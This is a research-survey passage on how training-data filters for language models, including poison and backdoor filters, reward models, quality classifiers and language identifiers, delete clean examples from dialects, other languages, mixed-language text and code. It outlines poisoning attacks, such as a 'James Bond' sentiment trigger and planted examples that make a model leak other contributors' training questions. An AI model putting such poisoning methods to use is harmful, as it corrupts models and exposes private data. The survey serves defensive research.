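A loss filter works only while the model has learned the clean examples but not the poisoned ones. Before fine-tuning, the model has learned neither, so almost every example has a high loss. The poisoned examples have slightly higher losses than the rest, presumably because their labels contradict their texts. After two epochs, the difference is large. Wan and colleagues found that validation accuracy was then only 4.5% below its value after ten epochs, while the attack succeeded only 21.4% of the time. Attack success rose most between the third and sixth epochs. By the sixth, the model had learned to associate "James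 Bond" with the "positive" label, and the poisoned examples had low losses like the rest.

The filter probably also deletes different clean examples depending on how long the model has trained. After two epochs, a clean example may have a high loss only because the model needs more time to learn it, as with the small subgroups that Maini and colleagues studied. After six epochs, the clean examples with the highest losses are those that the model still cannot fit, which are more likely to be ambiguous texts, labelling mistakes or isolated cases.

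A defender cannot easily tell which checkpoint to use. Wan and colleagues could compare checkpoints because they knew which examples were poisoned, but a defender has only the losses, which look plausible at every stage of training. Two epochs is not a general rule, since larger models in their tests learned the poison in fewer epochs. The best checkpoint presumably also depends on the learning rate and the amount of data.

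They also tested stopping the whole training run after two epochs. This limited the attack to 21.4%, compared with 35.2% for the filter, but lowered validation accuracy by 4.5% instead of 3.0%. Neither method is clearly better on these figures, though only the filter permanently removes particular examples from training.

### Filtering data that contains no poison

Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry, their filter based on the spread of each example's gradient, on four question-answering datasets with no poison. WebQA had 3,401 training examples, and the others had 5,000 each. Zhao and colleagues compared GradSentry with CUBE, which clusters the examples' hidden activations, and GraCeFul, which clusters their gradients. Both of these filters then choose which cluster to delete. The table gives the share of clean examples that each filter deleted.

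| Dataset | GradSentry | CUBE | GraCeFul |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 10.6% | 20.6% | 47.5% |
| FreebaseQA | 0.06% | 33.8% | 4.3% |
| CoQA | 0.06% | 43.2% | 22.4% |
| NQ | 0.6% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| Average | 2.8% | 26.6% | 20.6% |

GradSentry deleted an average of 2.8% of clean examples (keeping 97.17%), but the rate differed greatly between datasets. About 360 of the roughly 400 clean examples it deleted across the four datasets came from WebQA. Zhao and colleagues note that clean WebQA examples have a wider range of scores. GradSentry uses a fixed threshold of 0.7 when the scores show no clear gap, as is usual in clean data. In their full fine-tuning runs with poison present, the best threshold for WebQA was above 0.8, so 0.7 is probably too low for that dataset.

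GradSentry also deletes many clean WebQA examples when poison is present. With a tenth of the data poisoned, it had 100% recall in all sixteen combinations of dataset and attack, but its F1 on WebQA was only 70% to 73%. From these figures, its precision on WebQA works out to 54% to 58% and its false-positive rate to 8% to 10%, close to the 10.6% in the clean-only test. If the rate stayed at 10.6% with only 1% of the examples poisoned, the filter would delete more than ten clean WebQA examples for every poisoned one. On the other three datasets, the false-positive rate was below 1% with or without poison.

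GraCeFul's results show why filters also need to be tested on data with no poison. Its recall and F1 imply a precision of almost exactly 100% in all sixteen poisoned tests, so it deleted practically no clean examples. On the same datasets without poison, it deleted between 4% and 48% of the examples. Zhao and colleagues suggest that clustering methods may push examples into an abnormal group even when none are abnormal. When poison makes up a tenth of the data, it forms a natural second group. Without poison, a filter that looks for a second group has to make one out of clean examples. A developer who chose between the filters by F1 on heavily poisoned data would choose GraCeFul for WebQA, and could then lose nearly half of a clean dataset.

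Recall alone is an even worse guide. Zhao and colleagues also computed GradSentry's score from other layers of the model, keeping the automatic threshold. For several middle layers, the filter had 100% recall and an F1 of 18.18%, which together imply 10% precision. Poison made up 10% of the data, so the filter had flagged every example. On the best of those layers, a better threshold would have given an F1 of about 95%, so the poor result came more from the threshold than from the score.

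These tests are narrow, because the datasets contain questions with mostly short answers and the main experiments used Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023. Zhao and colleagues also tested the score on six other models with poisoned FreebaseQA data, and the best threshold ranged from about 0.70 to 0.80. A fixed fallback of 0.7 could therefore delete much more clean data with one model than with another, which their clean-only table does not test.

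### Deletions that gather in one source

*TraceGuard* also tests its filter on clean data alone and gives more detail about where the false positives fall. The data are image-text pairs, so the rates don't transfer to language-model demonstrations, but the filter faces a similar problem. It takes six measurements of each pair. Some show whether pairs with similar images also have similar texts. Others detect phrases that recur across the dataset, or show whether removing a phrase makes a text fit better with the texts of similar images.

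The filter then combines the measurements into five rankings and counts how many of them place a pair in their top 10%. This is supposed to protect legitimate rare examples, which may look extreme on one measurement for a harmless reason. To set how much to delete, the filter tries a fixed list of shares between 1% and 70% and selects one where the pairs to be deleted have much higher counts than the rest. If no share qualifies, it uses the smallest. A later step can replace the selection with a different group of pairs, such as those that share a suspicious phrase, but no step has the option of deleting nothing.

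On clean data, the filter deleted 5% of the examples from CC3M, a collection of web images and captions, and between 5% and 10% of the two sets from COCO, whose captions paid annotators wrote. The researchers then mixed equal numbers of examples from these three sets and from CIRR, a dataset for image search. The filter deleted 20% of the mixture, and the share deleted varied widely among the four sets.

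| Source within the mixture | Share of clean examples deleted |
|---|---|
| CC3M | 41.4% |
| CIRR | 25.8% |
| COCO, training set | 7.1% |
| COCO, validation set | 5.7% |

About 84% of the deletions came from CC3M and CIRR, which made up half of the mixture. CC3M's false-positive rate was eight times as high in the mixture as alone, probably because each example is measured and ranked relative to the rest of the data. Web captions vary more than captions that annotators wrote to a common set of instructions, so CC3M examples may look unusual next to COCO examples, though most look normal next to each other.

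A subgroup's false-positive rate can therefore depend on the other data in the mix. A filter that removes about 5% of the clean examples from each source when run on each separately may remove far more than 5% from some sources when run on the combined data. Post-training mixes combine many more sources than this one did, and those sources differ in length, format and language.

Agreement between several measurements did not reliably protect clean examples either. On CC3M alone, the filter deleted 43.5% of the clean pairs in the top 10% on at least three measurements, compared with 2.8% of those in the top 10% on none. The same pattern appeared in the mixture but not in the COCO validation set. A clean example can be unusual in several ways at once, such as a question in a rare language about a rare subject.

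Across nineteen attack setups, the filter caught an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and wrongly deleted an average of 5.4% of the clean ones. The share of clean examples deleted ranged from zero to 16.2% across these setups. It also depended on the pretrained encoder that turned images and texts into numbers. For the attack called Shadowcast, the filter caught every poisoned example with each of two encoders, but it deleted 7.4% of the clean examples with one and 49.9% with the other.

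### Comparing a filter with random deletion

If a filter deletes 10% of a dataset and the attack stops working, the smaller dataset might be the reason. *TraceGuard* tests this with a matched control, which deletes the same number of examples at random. A second control deletes every poisoned example and no clean ones. For the BadCLIP++ attack, the averages over three models per condition were as follows.

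| Examples deleted | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 98.1% |
| Random, same number as the filter | 88.8% | 95.5% |
| Chosen by the filter | 4.2% | 94.5% |
| All poisoned examples, no clean ones | 5.6% | 94.1% |

Random deletion had no effect on the attack, so the filter's benefit came from which examples it deleted. Accuracy fell by about four points even when no clean examples were missing, so the drop after filtering was not necessarily collateral damage.

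For other attacks, a further control separated the effect of deleting poison from that of deleting clean examples by removing only the poisoned examples that the filter had caught. For Shadowcast, accuracy was 90.2% with no filter, 72.0% with the filter, and 69.7% when only the detected poison was removed. Removing the poison therefore accounted for the whole loss. MP-Nav, a similar attack, gave much the same result. These figures come from one training run each, and from cases where the poisoned examples evidently also taught the model something useful, which may be less common in language data.

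Without controls like these, a researcher can easily misjudge why accuracy dropped after filtering. The drop may come from the smaller dataset, the absence of the poison, or the absence of particular clean examples, and only the last of these is specific to the filter's mistakes. Random deletion can show the effect of a smaller dataset, but not the effect of losing most of one subgroup, because it removes a proportional share of every subgroup.

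### Filters that find little or nothing

A filter that misses the poison usually still deletes clean data at the same rate. *TraceGuard* includes a baseline that deletes the pairs whose image and text match least well. Its recall ranged from 0% to 100% across the nineteen attacks, but it always deleted between 3.5% and 5.2% of the clean examples. When the researchers reduced the amount of BadCLIP++ poison, the main filter deleted 10% of the dataset at each of the four poisoning rates they tried between zero and 5%, but caught none of the poisoned examples.

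*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* reports a comparable result for post-training data. The attacker wants the model to reveal other people's training questions. They submit an ordinary mathematics problem with its solution, and a second example whose prompt asks for a question on a given topic and whose response is the same problem. A model trained on enough of these examples learns to answer such requests with questions from its training data. With 100 poisoned examples, the share of other contributors' questions that one model reproduced almost word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.4%.

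The researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and ran three anomaly detectors for text. They applied each detector to the prompts, to the responses, and to both together, for nine tests in total, and set each cutoff to flag 2% of the examples after removing duplicates. Five of the nine tests caught no poisoned examples, so every example they flagged was clean. Flagging 2% at random would have caught about two poisoned examples. Two more tests had a precision of 2%, about the same as chance.

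The other two tests used CVDD, a detector that learns a small set of vectors describing normal text. Its precision was 13.6% on prompts and responses together and 36.9% on responses alone. On responses alone, its recall was 38.8%, and it flagged about 38 poisoned and 65 clean examples. That is far better than chance, but the detector deleted more clean data than poison and missed most of the poisoned examples. It may have done best on responses because a response that consists of a question is unusual in a dataset of worked solutions.

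The false-positive rate was low in all the tests because the cutoff allowed few deletions. When the detector read whole examples, the rate was about 2% or less. In five of the tests, however, the developer would have lost about 2% of the clean text without any benefit.

They also tried a language model as a judge, which is closer to the quality filters that developers already use. It rated each example on criteria such as relevance to the task, safety and privacy. Its recall was 4.1% and its precision 1.7%. By calculation, it flagged about 230 clean examples and four poisoned ones, so it deleted about twice as much clean data as the anomaly detectors. A clean example can evidently fail such a review more easily than a poisoned one written to look ordinary.

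Earlier work on images had pointed to the same problem. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack meant to make a classifier give one chosen picture a particular wrong label. The attack very slightly alters training images from the class with that label, so that training on them pushes the model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the chosen picture with the wrong label. The altered images keep their correct labels, and no pixel value changes by more than 16 on the usual 0 to 255 scale. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack worked 90% of the time on a standard network.

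Geiping and colleagues poisoned 4% of the dataset and measured how far each image lay from the centre of its class in the network's hidden activations. Poisoned and clean images had similar distances, and they describe the effect on filters as "almost-random guessing". CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and the attack alters images of only one class, so 40% of that class was poisoned. A filter that guessed at random within the class would delete 1.5 clean images for every poisoned one, or nine if 1% of the dataset were poisoned. If the defender didn't know which class to search, random guessing over the whole dataset with 4% poisoned would delete 24 clean images for every poisoned one.

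### No breakdown by language, dialect or skill

None of these five papers reports false positives by language, dialect or skill. Zhao and colleagues give separate rates for four datasets, but all four contain questions in English. The table of sources in *TraceGuard* is the closest to a subgroup breakdown, but a source only loosely indicates the kind of text or image it contains. *TraceGuard* warns that unequal removal rates could change the composition of the remaining data.

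Overall false-positive rates could hide large differences between data sources. A filter with a false-positive rate of 5% could delete every example from the multilingual source in the Olmo 3 mix. The published figures contain no evidence that a filter has done this, but they could not show it if one had.

Researchers could produce such a breakdown by labeling the clean examples that a filter deletes, without running new experiments. In some cases they already had usable labels. The examples in the instruction-tuning experiment came from ten named datasets, and Wan and colleagues observe that the toxicity datasets were more varied than the sentiment ones. A loss filter may well have deleted more from the varied datasets, but Wan and colleagues give only one figure for all ten.

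## Minority dialects, non-English text and mixed languages

None of those poisoning experiments broke down false positives by dialect or language, so the evidence on these subgroups comes from other tools that score text. Some comes from post-training, in tests of reward models and of a quality scorer for instruction data, but most comes from pretraining, where developers filter billions of web pages. These tools aren't designed to detect poison, but they usually compare text with standard English prose, much as a perplexity filter does.

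### Reward models and African American Language

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score that predicts how much people would like the response. Developers train it on preference pairs and normally use it to guide further training. They can also use it as a filter by scoring demonstrations for quality and deleting the ones with the lowest scores.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models for bias against African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation that Black people in the United States and Canada speak. They removed the programming items from RewardBench, a public benchmark in which each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. This left 1,843 items, nearly all in White Mainstream English, the variety that people often treat as standard. They then translated every prompt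 and response into African American Language, using ten rules that change the grammar and ten that change the spelling to match pronunciation. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" becomes "What my partner iPhone PIN?" The meaning stays the same, so an unbiased reward model should rank the responses in the same order.

All 17 models ranked the responses less accurately in the translated version. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In the PIN example, one model scored a refusal highest when the question was in mainstream English, but scored the answer "1234" highest when the question was in African American Language.

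The raw scores fell too, with every model scoring the mainstream version of a response higher on average. Mire and colleagues measured the difference with Cohen's d, which is the average difference divided by a standard deviation. A d of 0.5 is usually considered a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The models' values ranged from 0.44 to 1.03, with a median of 0.65. If the differences follow a normal distribution, a d of 0.65 means that the mainstream version scores higher about 74% of the time. Even when the prompt was in African American Language, all 17 models scored a mainstream response above one in that dialect, with d between 0.34 and 0.85.

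The results for text written by people were much less clear. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs, mostly tweets in African American Language matched with versions that people had rewritten in mainstream English. Six models scored the mainstream versions higher, nine scored the dialect versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. Tweets have no prompt, so the researchers left that field blank, and it is unclear how reward models handle this. As for the rule-based translations, linguistics students who speak the dialect rated the naturalness of texts produced by the spelling rules at 3.01 out of 5, so the reward models may partly have penalised awkward writing. The penalty for dialect as people write it is probably smaller than the first test suggests, and for some models there may be none.

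### What such a filter would delete

One way to filter with a reward model is to remove preference pairs in which the model disagrees with the recorded label, on the theory that the label is probably wrong. Based on the 17 models' accuracies, this rule would delete an average of about 22% of the mainstream pairs and 26% of the same pairs in African American Language.

The effect of a score threshold is harder to estimate. Suppose the threshold deletes the lowest-scoring 10% of mainstream demonstrations, and the scores in both dialects follow normal distributions with the same spread. If the dialect scores are lower by δ standard deviations, the filter deletes this share of the dialect demonstrations:

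share deleted = Φ(−1.28 + δ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. The published d is not the same as δ. In a paired comparison, d usually divides by the standard deviation of the differences between two versions of the same text, which is smaller than the spread between texts when the two versions get similar scores. If ρ is the correlation between the scores of the two versions, then δ = d·√(2(1 − ρ)). With d = 0.65, the filter deletes about 26% of the dialect demonstrations if ρ is 0.5, and about 16% if ρ is 0.9. Both are well above 10%, but neither shows the near-total deletion that a d of 0.65 might suggest.

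The harm also depends on whether the filter scores prompts or responses. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. Losing responses in the dialect may therefore do these users little harm, but losing prompts in it is worse because the model gets fewer chances to learn what they are asking. A filter that scores the prompt and response together deletes both.

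Mire and colleagues show that the dialect is scarce in the preference data used to train reward models, and they think this may partly explain the accuracy drop. If so, a developer who filters new preference data with a biased reward model makes the dialect even scarcer in the next reward model's training data.

### Filters for English web pages

Pretraining filters have a longer record, and an early type was the blocklist. The developers of C4, a large collection of web text, removed every document that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine's autocompletions clean. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examines the removed documents, including whether the filter disproportionately affected those that mention minority identities or were probably written in non-white dialects of English. The concern is reasonable because the list includes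 "sex" and several slurs, so the filter can remove sex education along with pornography, and descriptions of abuse along with the abuse itself.

For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI filtered web pages with a classifier that scored them by their resemblance to Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tests a replica of this filter on articles from American high school newspapers. These articles suit the test because they all belong to one genre, while their writers live in very different places, which the researchers identified by the schools' ZIP codes. The filter was more likely to rate text from wealthier, more educated and urban areas as high quality.

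*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to 10.3 million websites with an "about me" or "about us" page. The researchers extracted the site creators' occupations, interests and locations from that page, then ran ten filters on another page from the same site. Six filters judge quality, and four identify English. For most of them, the researchers simulated deleting the 10% of pages with the lowest scores. The table shows the occupation or role that lost most under five of these filters.

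| Filter | Group that lost most | Share of its pages deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Replica of the GPT-3 classifier | Home inspectors | 33% |
| Classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites | Quilters | 25% |
| Classifier trained on Wikipedia | Wedding planners | 21% |
| CLD3, an English identifier | Lighting designers | 24% |
| fastText, an English identifier | Lighting designers | 19% |

The classifiers seem to select mostly by subject. Those trained on pages that Reddit or Wikipedia links to gave high scores to news sites, and those trained on Wikipedia favoured entertainment and science. The removal of home inspectors' pages is therefore little evidence that they are badly written. Lucy and colleagues also found a small but significant tendency for the classifiers to remove more pages by people in less prestigious occupations, but no significant relationship with a country's GDP. Nearly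 all the filters removed more of organisations' pages than of individuals', although Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors.

One of the ten filters computes each page's perplexity under a simple language model trained on Wikipedia. Across 50 topics, its average scores correlated at 0.86 with fastText's English scores but only 0.38 with those of the classifier trained on Wikipedia. Filters based on the same reference text can therefore remove different data, and a perplexity filter may work largely as a filter for conventional English.

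Region mattered most for the English identifiers. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Part of the reason is that 29% of the Eastern Asian sites sell equipment and similar goods, and their pages consist largely of product names. But after accounting for topic, page length and other factors, all four identifiers still gave pages from Asia the lowest English scores of any continent. Lucy and colleagues found that the low scores came from both English paragraphs full of foreign names and places and paragraphs in another language.

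*AboutMe* covers only pages that fastText had already rated as probably English, so it misses English pages that fastText rejected. It also does not examine race, so it provides little direct evidence about African American Language.

### Identifying the language

A developer who wants to treat each language separately must first know which language each example is in. Language identifiers usually learn from labelled text, and many of them struggle with rare languages. Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?*, explain why with Bayes' rule. The identifier chooses the language ℓ that maximises

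P(X | ℓ) · P(ℓ)

where P(X | ℓ) is the probability of the text X in that language and P(ℓ) is the language's overall frequency. Suppose English makes up 40% of the text and a rare language one millionth. A text might be a hundred times more probable in the rare language, with P(X | ℓ) = 10⁻² against 10⁻⁴. The products are then 10⁻⁸ for the rare language and 4 × 10⁻⁵ for English, so the identifier labels the text English. A developer would hardly notice, since mislabelling every text in the rare language barely changes the overall accuracy.

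The usual remedy is to train the identifier on a larger share of rare-language text than occurs in reality, but the identifier may then accept too much text in other languages. Dent and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Caswell and colleagues. In it, an identifier has 99% precision and 99% recall on a balanced test, and the web contains 10,000 documents in the rare language among 100 billion. The identifier finds 9,900 of the 10,000. If it also wrongly accepts 0.01% of the other documents, it adds 10 million false positives, and only about one document in a thousand of the resulting collection is in the right language. The result could be worse, because 99% precision and recall on a balanced test are compatible with a false-positive rate of 1%, which would add a billion wrong documents.

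Post-training datasets are far smaller, which reduces the problem. In a mix of 2.25 million demonstrations, the size of the larger Olmo 3 reasoning mix, a false-positive rate of 0.01% for a given language gives about 225 wrong labels. That hardly matters for French, but if the mix contains only 200 demonstrations in some rare language, more than half of what the identifier labels as that language is something else. Someone who inspects those demonstrations and finds mostly junk may reasonably decide to drop the whole language.

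Language identifiers have no label for some languages, such as Louisiana Creole, which a few thousand people speak and a revival movement uses online. Platforms often treat it as French, and when Dent and colleagues entered a sentence into Google Translate, it detected Bambara, a West African language. An English-based quality filter applied afterwards would judge the text under the wrong label.

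Dent and colleagues argue that language identifiers should use context, such as where a text was posted, to narrow down the plausible languages. Older identifiers like CLD2 accepted such hints, while newer ones like fastText cannot easily use them. Post-training developers often have this context because their data comes from named sources, some of which record the language of each example. Developers who run a general identifier over such data may be ignoring better information than it provides.

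### Quality scores in other languages

After identifying a text's language, the developer still has to score its quality. The simplest way is to reuse an English scorer, but the same score may indicate a different level of quality in another language. Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) measured this for web text in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*. They translated about 5 million pages from 100 languages into English, scored the translations with existing English classifiers, and trained a small network to predict those scores from embeddings of the original pages. For languages missing from its training, the network still tended to score encyclopedia-style text above ordinary web pages, but it gave lower scores overall. A single threshold for all languages would therefore delete more text in the unfamiliar languages, even where the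 quality was the same.

In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on four Nordic languages and ran it on French pages. It ranked the pages in nearly the same order as a French classifier did (a rank correlation of 0.88), but its scores were so low that the best tenth of the pages started at about 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. A cutoff of 0.5 would delete almost everything in French. These studies avoid the problem by keeping a fixed share of each language, so that pages are compared only with others in the same language.

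The reference examples matter as well as the threshold. In *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained a separate classifier for each language to tell ordinary web pages from high-quality examples, such as exam questions and human-written answers. One source of high-quality examples was a set of exam questions in 44 languages, whose German portion came mostly from driving tests. When the classifiers were trained on this source alone, models trained on the filtered text performed worse overall than models trained on unfiltered text. A combination of five sources worked best.

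With that combination, filtering clearly helped. Messmer and colleagues kept the top 10% of pages in Chinese, German and French, and small models trained on them needed about a sixth as much training to match models trained on unfiltered text. They kept 56% of the Arabic pages and 65% of the Danish ones, because a stricter cutoff would have left too little text, and the improvements were smaller. The French model trained on filtered text did better on most of the nine tests but worse on two, including one made up of factual questions.

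Turki and colleagues then tested whether a single classifier trained on many languages could replace the separate ones. For each condition, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model and averaged its accuracy over tests in the relevant language.

| Language and share of pages kept | No filter | Classifier for that language | Classifier for many languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, 10% | 40.24% | 41.90% | 42.36% |
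| Spanish, 10% | 36.35% | 37.53% | 38.55% |
| French, 10% | 39.54% | 40.89% | 40.64% |
| Arabic, 56% | not given | 37.08% | 37.58% |
| Arabic, 20% | not given | 36.52% | 37.10% |
| Arabic, 10% | not given | 36.64% | 37.00% |

Arabic results got worse whenever the filter became stricter. There is less Arabic web text, so at the 10% setting the researchers had to repeat each page ten times to fill the training run, and this did not make up for the missing pages. The losses were small, about half a percentage point, but they appeared in all four comparisons with the 56% setting. Changing the random seed moved the results by about 0.3 points.

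For French, the cutoff was also too strict. When Turki and colleagues kept 15% of the French pages instead of 10%, accuracy with the many-language classifier rose from 40.64% to 42.09%, more than the 0.8 points that a new seed could account for. Spanish improved by less than half a point. The 10% cutoff came from earlier work, which suggests that a threshold that suits one language and classifier can be wrong for another.

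Turki and colleagues also tried filtering French with a classifier trained only on related languages, such as Spanish and Italian. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the French classifier's, lower than the Nordic classifier's. They suspect that the classifier learned grammatical patterns that do not quite fit French. They may be right, but the two classifiers also used different collections of good examples, which could explain part of the gap.

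Sabolčec and colleagues tested for cultural bias with questions about particular countries. Their 8-billion-parameter model answered 64% of the questions about France correctly before the last stage of training, and 57% after training on data selected by the adapted English classifier. On questions about Japan, this version scored 72%, while a version trained on data selected by a classifier built directly from examples in many languages scored 79%. The first version did better on China, and the averages over all countries were nearly equal, so the researchers conclude that adapting an English classifier does not in itself introduce cultural bias.

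The evidence for that is thin. The French scores are consistent with 9 and then 8 correct answers on a 14-question test, so the whole drop may be one answer. Results were similarly mixed in a separate test of models trained on a single language, where the adapted classifier did worse on Chinese and better on Japanese, French and Portuguese. These cultural comparisons also lack a model trained the same way on unfiltered text, so they can show whether one filter is worse than another but not how much regional knowledge filtering removes. Languages outside the 100 with the most web text are probably most at risk, but nobody has measured their loss. Few tests exist for them, so the researchers could only check that the scores roughly agreed with those of large language models acting as judges.

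### Text that mixes languages

People who speak two languages often use both in one message, and legitimate data such as translation exercises and language lessons mixes languages deliberately. The direct evidence on how filters treat this text is from pretraining. In the *AboutMe* data, regions whose pages contained more non-English paragraphs had lower English scores, with an average correlation of −0.79 across the four language identifiers. Some pages switched between languages, and others repeated the same content in a second language. Lucy and colleagues point out that developers usually apply identifiers to a whole document and that some identifiers assume it has only one language. If a shop in Poland describes its goods in Polish and then in English, a filter may therefore remove the English text too. CLD2 removed 9% of the pages by language teachers, compared with about 5% of all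 pages.

Outlier scores have a similar difficulty, since a switch of language is hard to predict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 20-token response has a loss of 1.0 on every token, which gives a perplexity of 2.7. If two of those tokens are switches with a loss of 8 each, the average loss rises to 1.7 and the perplexity to 5.5, even though a bilingual reader would find the whole response ordinary. ONION, a defence that removes words whose absence makes a text more predictable, would probably delete the borrowed words.

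Quality classifiers may learn the same preference from their training examples. Turki and colleagues left samples that combined languages out of their high-quality examples because they wanted to study each language separately. That was sensible for their experiment, but a classifier trained this way has no examples of good mixed-language text to learn from.

Some text looks like a mix of languages but is written in just one. Dent and colleagues quote a French officer's account from the 1860s that records the Mediterranean Lingua Franca, an extinct contact language. In one sentence the pronouns are French, the animal names Arabic and the verbs from other Romance languages. A language identifier that covers only the source languages would treat it as a jumble of them. Modern creoles that draw most of their vocabulary from a larger language are vulnerable for the same reason.

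In post-training, the clearest example is the Olmo 3 developers' rule against demonstrations with too many Chinese characters. The rule helps remove reasoning that drifts into Chinese, which a user who reads only English can't check. A model trained on enough of it will probably drift in the same way. But the rule can also remove demonstrations that need Chinese characters, such as an answer to an English question about a line of classical Chinese poetry, or a translation of a business letter into Chinese, which needs many. Applying the rule only when the prompt and final answer are entirely in English would spare these cases.

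Even when a demonstration really does drift between languages, it may be valuable. If the final answer is correct, the reasoning was good enough to reach it, even in mixed languages. If models switch languages more often on long or difficult problems, a rule against switching also removes a disproportionate share of the difficult problems. A developer can check for this before deleting anything by comparing how often other attempts succeed on the problems in the flagged and unflagged demonstrations.

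### The case for filtering this data

A lot of non-English training data is bad, and keeping the bad data would not help the speakers of any language. Messmer and colleagues found that 37.1% of the Arabic samples in the Aya Collection, a large multilingual set of prompts and responses, contained a marker for text the software could not represent, and they deleted those samples. Dent and colleagues list other junk, which language identifiers mistake for rare languages, including badly converted PDFs, strings of emoji, and words with a space between every letter.

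Instruction data has problems of its own, because developers often produce it by translating English sets. In post-training, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *M-DaQ*, describe three common faults in translated responses: errors already present in the English original, mistakes by the translation software, and answers that ignore local conditions. Their scorer learned from about 2,300 examples in each of 18 languages, in which human experts had revised a response. For each instruction i, with the revised response p and the original response n, training reduces

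max(‖vᵢ − vₚ‖₂ − ‖vᵢ − vₙ‖₂ + ε, 0)

where the v's are embeddings and ε is a margin. This moves the instruction closer to the revised response than to the original one. The resulting score is a distance, as in some outlier filters, but the reference is what experts in each language consider a good answer, and the bulk of the dataset plays no part in it.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues used the scorer to pick the best examples from a multilingual version of Alpaca, a set of 52,000 demonstrations. For every six chosen by score alone, they added one from a group of similar examples that the selection had not yet covered. An automatic judge rated answers from a model trained on the selection as better than or equal to those from a model trained on everything in 60% to 63% of comparisons across three tests. Native speakers of six of the languages did so in 78% to 85% of comparisons on average. Their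 ratings ranged from 58% for Greek on one test to 94% for Korean on all three. The gains were larger in less-resourced languages such as Tagalog and Malay than in Dutch and Polish.

These rates count ties as wins, so two identical models would each score above 50% if the judge declared any ties. The human results for most languages are still far too high for ties alone to be a likely explanation. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of removing bad translations from that of choosing varied examples. It also gives no false-positive rate, so the selection may have dropped many good examples in Greek or Tagalog without visible harm on these tests.

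A filter can improve a model's performance in a language even if it deletes much of the data in that language, as long as the scorer was given good examples in it and enough text remains. A poison filter usually has no such examples. It scores text against a reference instead, and small languages contribute little to that reference.

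## Rare skills and hard but correct demonstrations

A filter can undervalue a skill, as it can a language, because the scoring model knows little about it. Hard problems face a further risk because developers often check a problem by having a model attempt it. If every attempt fails, either the problem is faulty or the model is too weak. Nearly all the evidence on both risks comes from quality filters.

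### How a language-model grader treated code

*AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) filtered Alpaca, a set of 52,002 demonstrations generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. It used ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of each response from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 examples rated 4.5 or higher. The filter improved the trained models overall. When three people compared answers to 160 prompts, the model trained on the filtered data won 63 times, tied 64 and lost 33 against the model trained on all the data. Models trained on 9,229 randomly chosen examples did worse than those trained on the filtered data, so the improvement came from which examples ChatGPT chose.

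This improvement did not extend to coding. The smaller filtered model matched or beat the unfiltered one on 22 of 29 skills but had no advantage on the other seven, which included code generation. To find out why, Chen and colleagues counted the examples that contained the words Python, Java, C++ or C#. The filter had kept 85 of these 718 examples, so it had deleted 88.16% of the code examples, compared with 82.25% of the whole dataset.

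At the average survival rate, about 127 code examples would have remained after filtering, but a third fewer did. Code's share of the training data fell from 1.4% to 0.9%. The shortfall is about four standard deviations, too large to plausibly be chance, although searching for four words is a crude way to find code.

Chen and colleagues blame these deletions for the weaker coding, but their benchmark results don't clearly support this. On HumanEval, a test of 164 short programming problems, the smaller model scored 12.20% with filtering and 11.69% without, and the larger one scored 15.86% and 15.74% respectively. Each difference amounts to less than one problem. The models solved so few problems that a loss would have been hard to detect.

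The counts also don't show that ChatGPT was a poor judge of code, because the original code may have contained more mistakes than the other responses. The published ratings suggest another possibility, that ChatGPT deducted points for brevity even though the instructions asked only about accuracy. Chen and colleagues applied the same filter to Dolly, a set of 15,000 demonstrations written by people. One response in Dolly defined a bicameral legislature as "A legislative body comprised of two separate chambers." ChatGPT called this accurate but gave it 4.0 because it lacked examples, so the filter deleted it. Another response listed seven crops grown in California, as instructed, and lost a point because California grows others. Working code with no explanation could lose points in the same way.

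Small deductions like these had a large effect. ChatGPT rated examples in half-point steps, and a threshold of 4.0 would have kept about 39,000 Alpaca examples. About 30,000 examples, more than half the dataset, must therefore have been rated exactly 4.0 and missed the cutoff by one step.

Liu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *CoachLM*, cite the lost code examples as a warning. They argue that discarding most of a dataset can leave too few instructions in some categories and weaken the model there, so they rewrite poor examples instead of deleting them. Professional language experts examined about 6,000 Alpaca examples for them and found faults in 46.8%, leaving 53.2% without any. The ChatGPT filter kept only 17.7% of the dataset. If the experts' sample was representative, examples that the filter deleted but the experts would have passed made up at least 35% of the dataset. Some of these deletions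 may have been right, since language experts can miss errors in code or mathematics.

### Graders that reward presentation

*Seed-Coder* (2025), ByteDance's report on its open code models, describes a similar bias in pretraining data. The developers had a language model rate web pages about code from 0 to 10. Online shops, pages about colours and documentation sites consistently scored high because their formatting was standardised, while forums and discussion sites scored lower despite containing valuable material. The developers regarded this as a bias to correct. Programmers often use forums to discuss rare errors and obscure tools, so a filter that favours tidy pages probably removes much of the material on rare skills.

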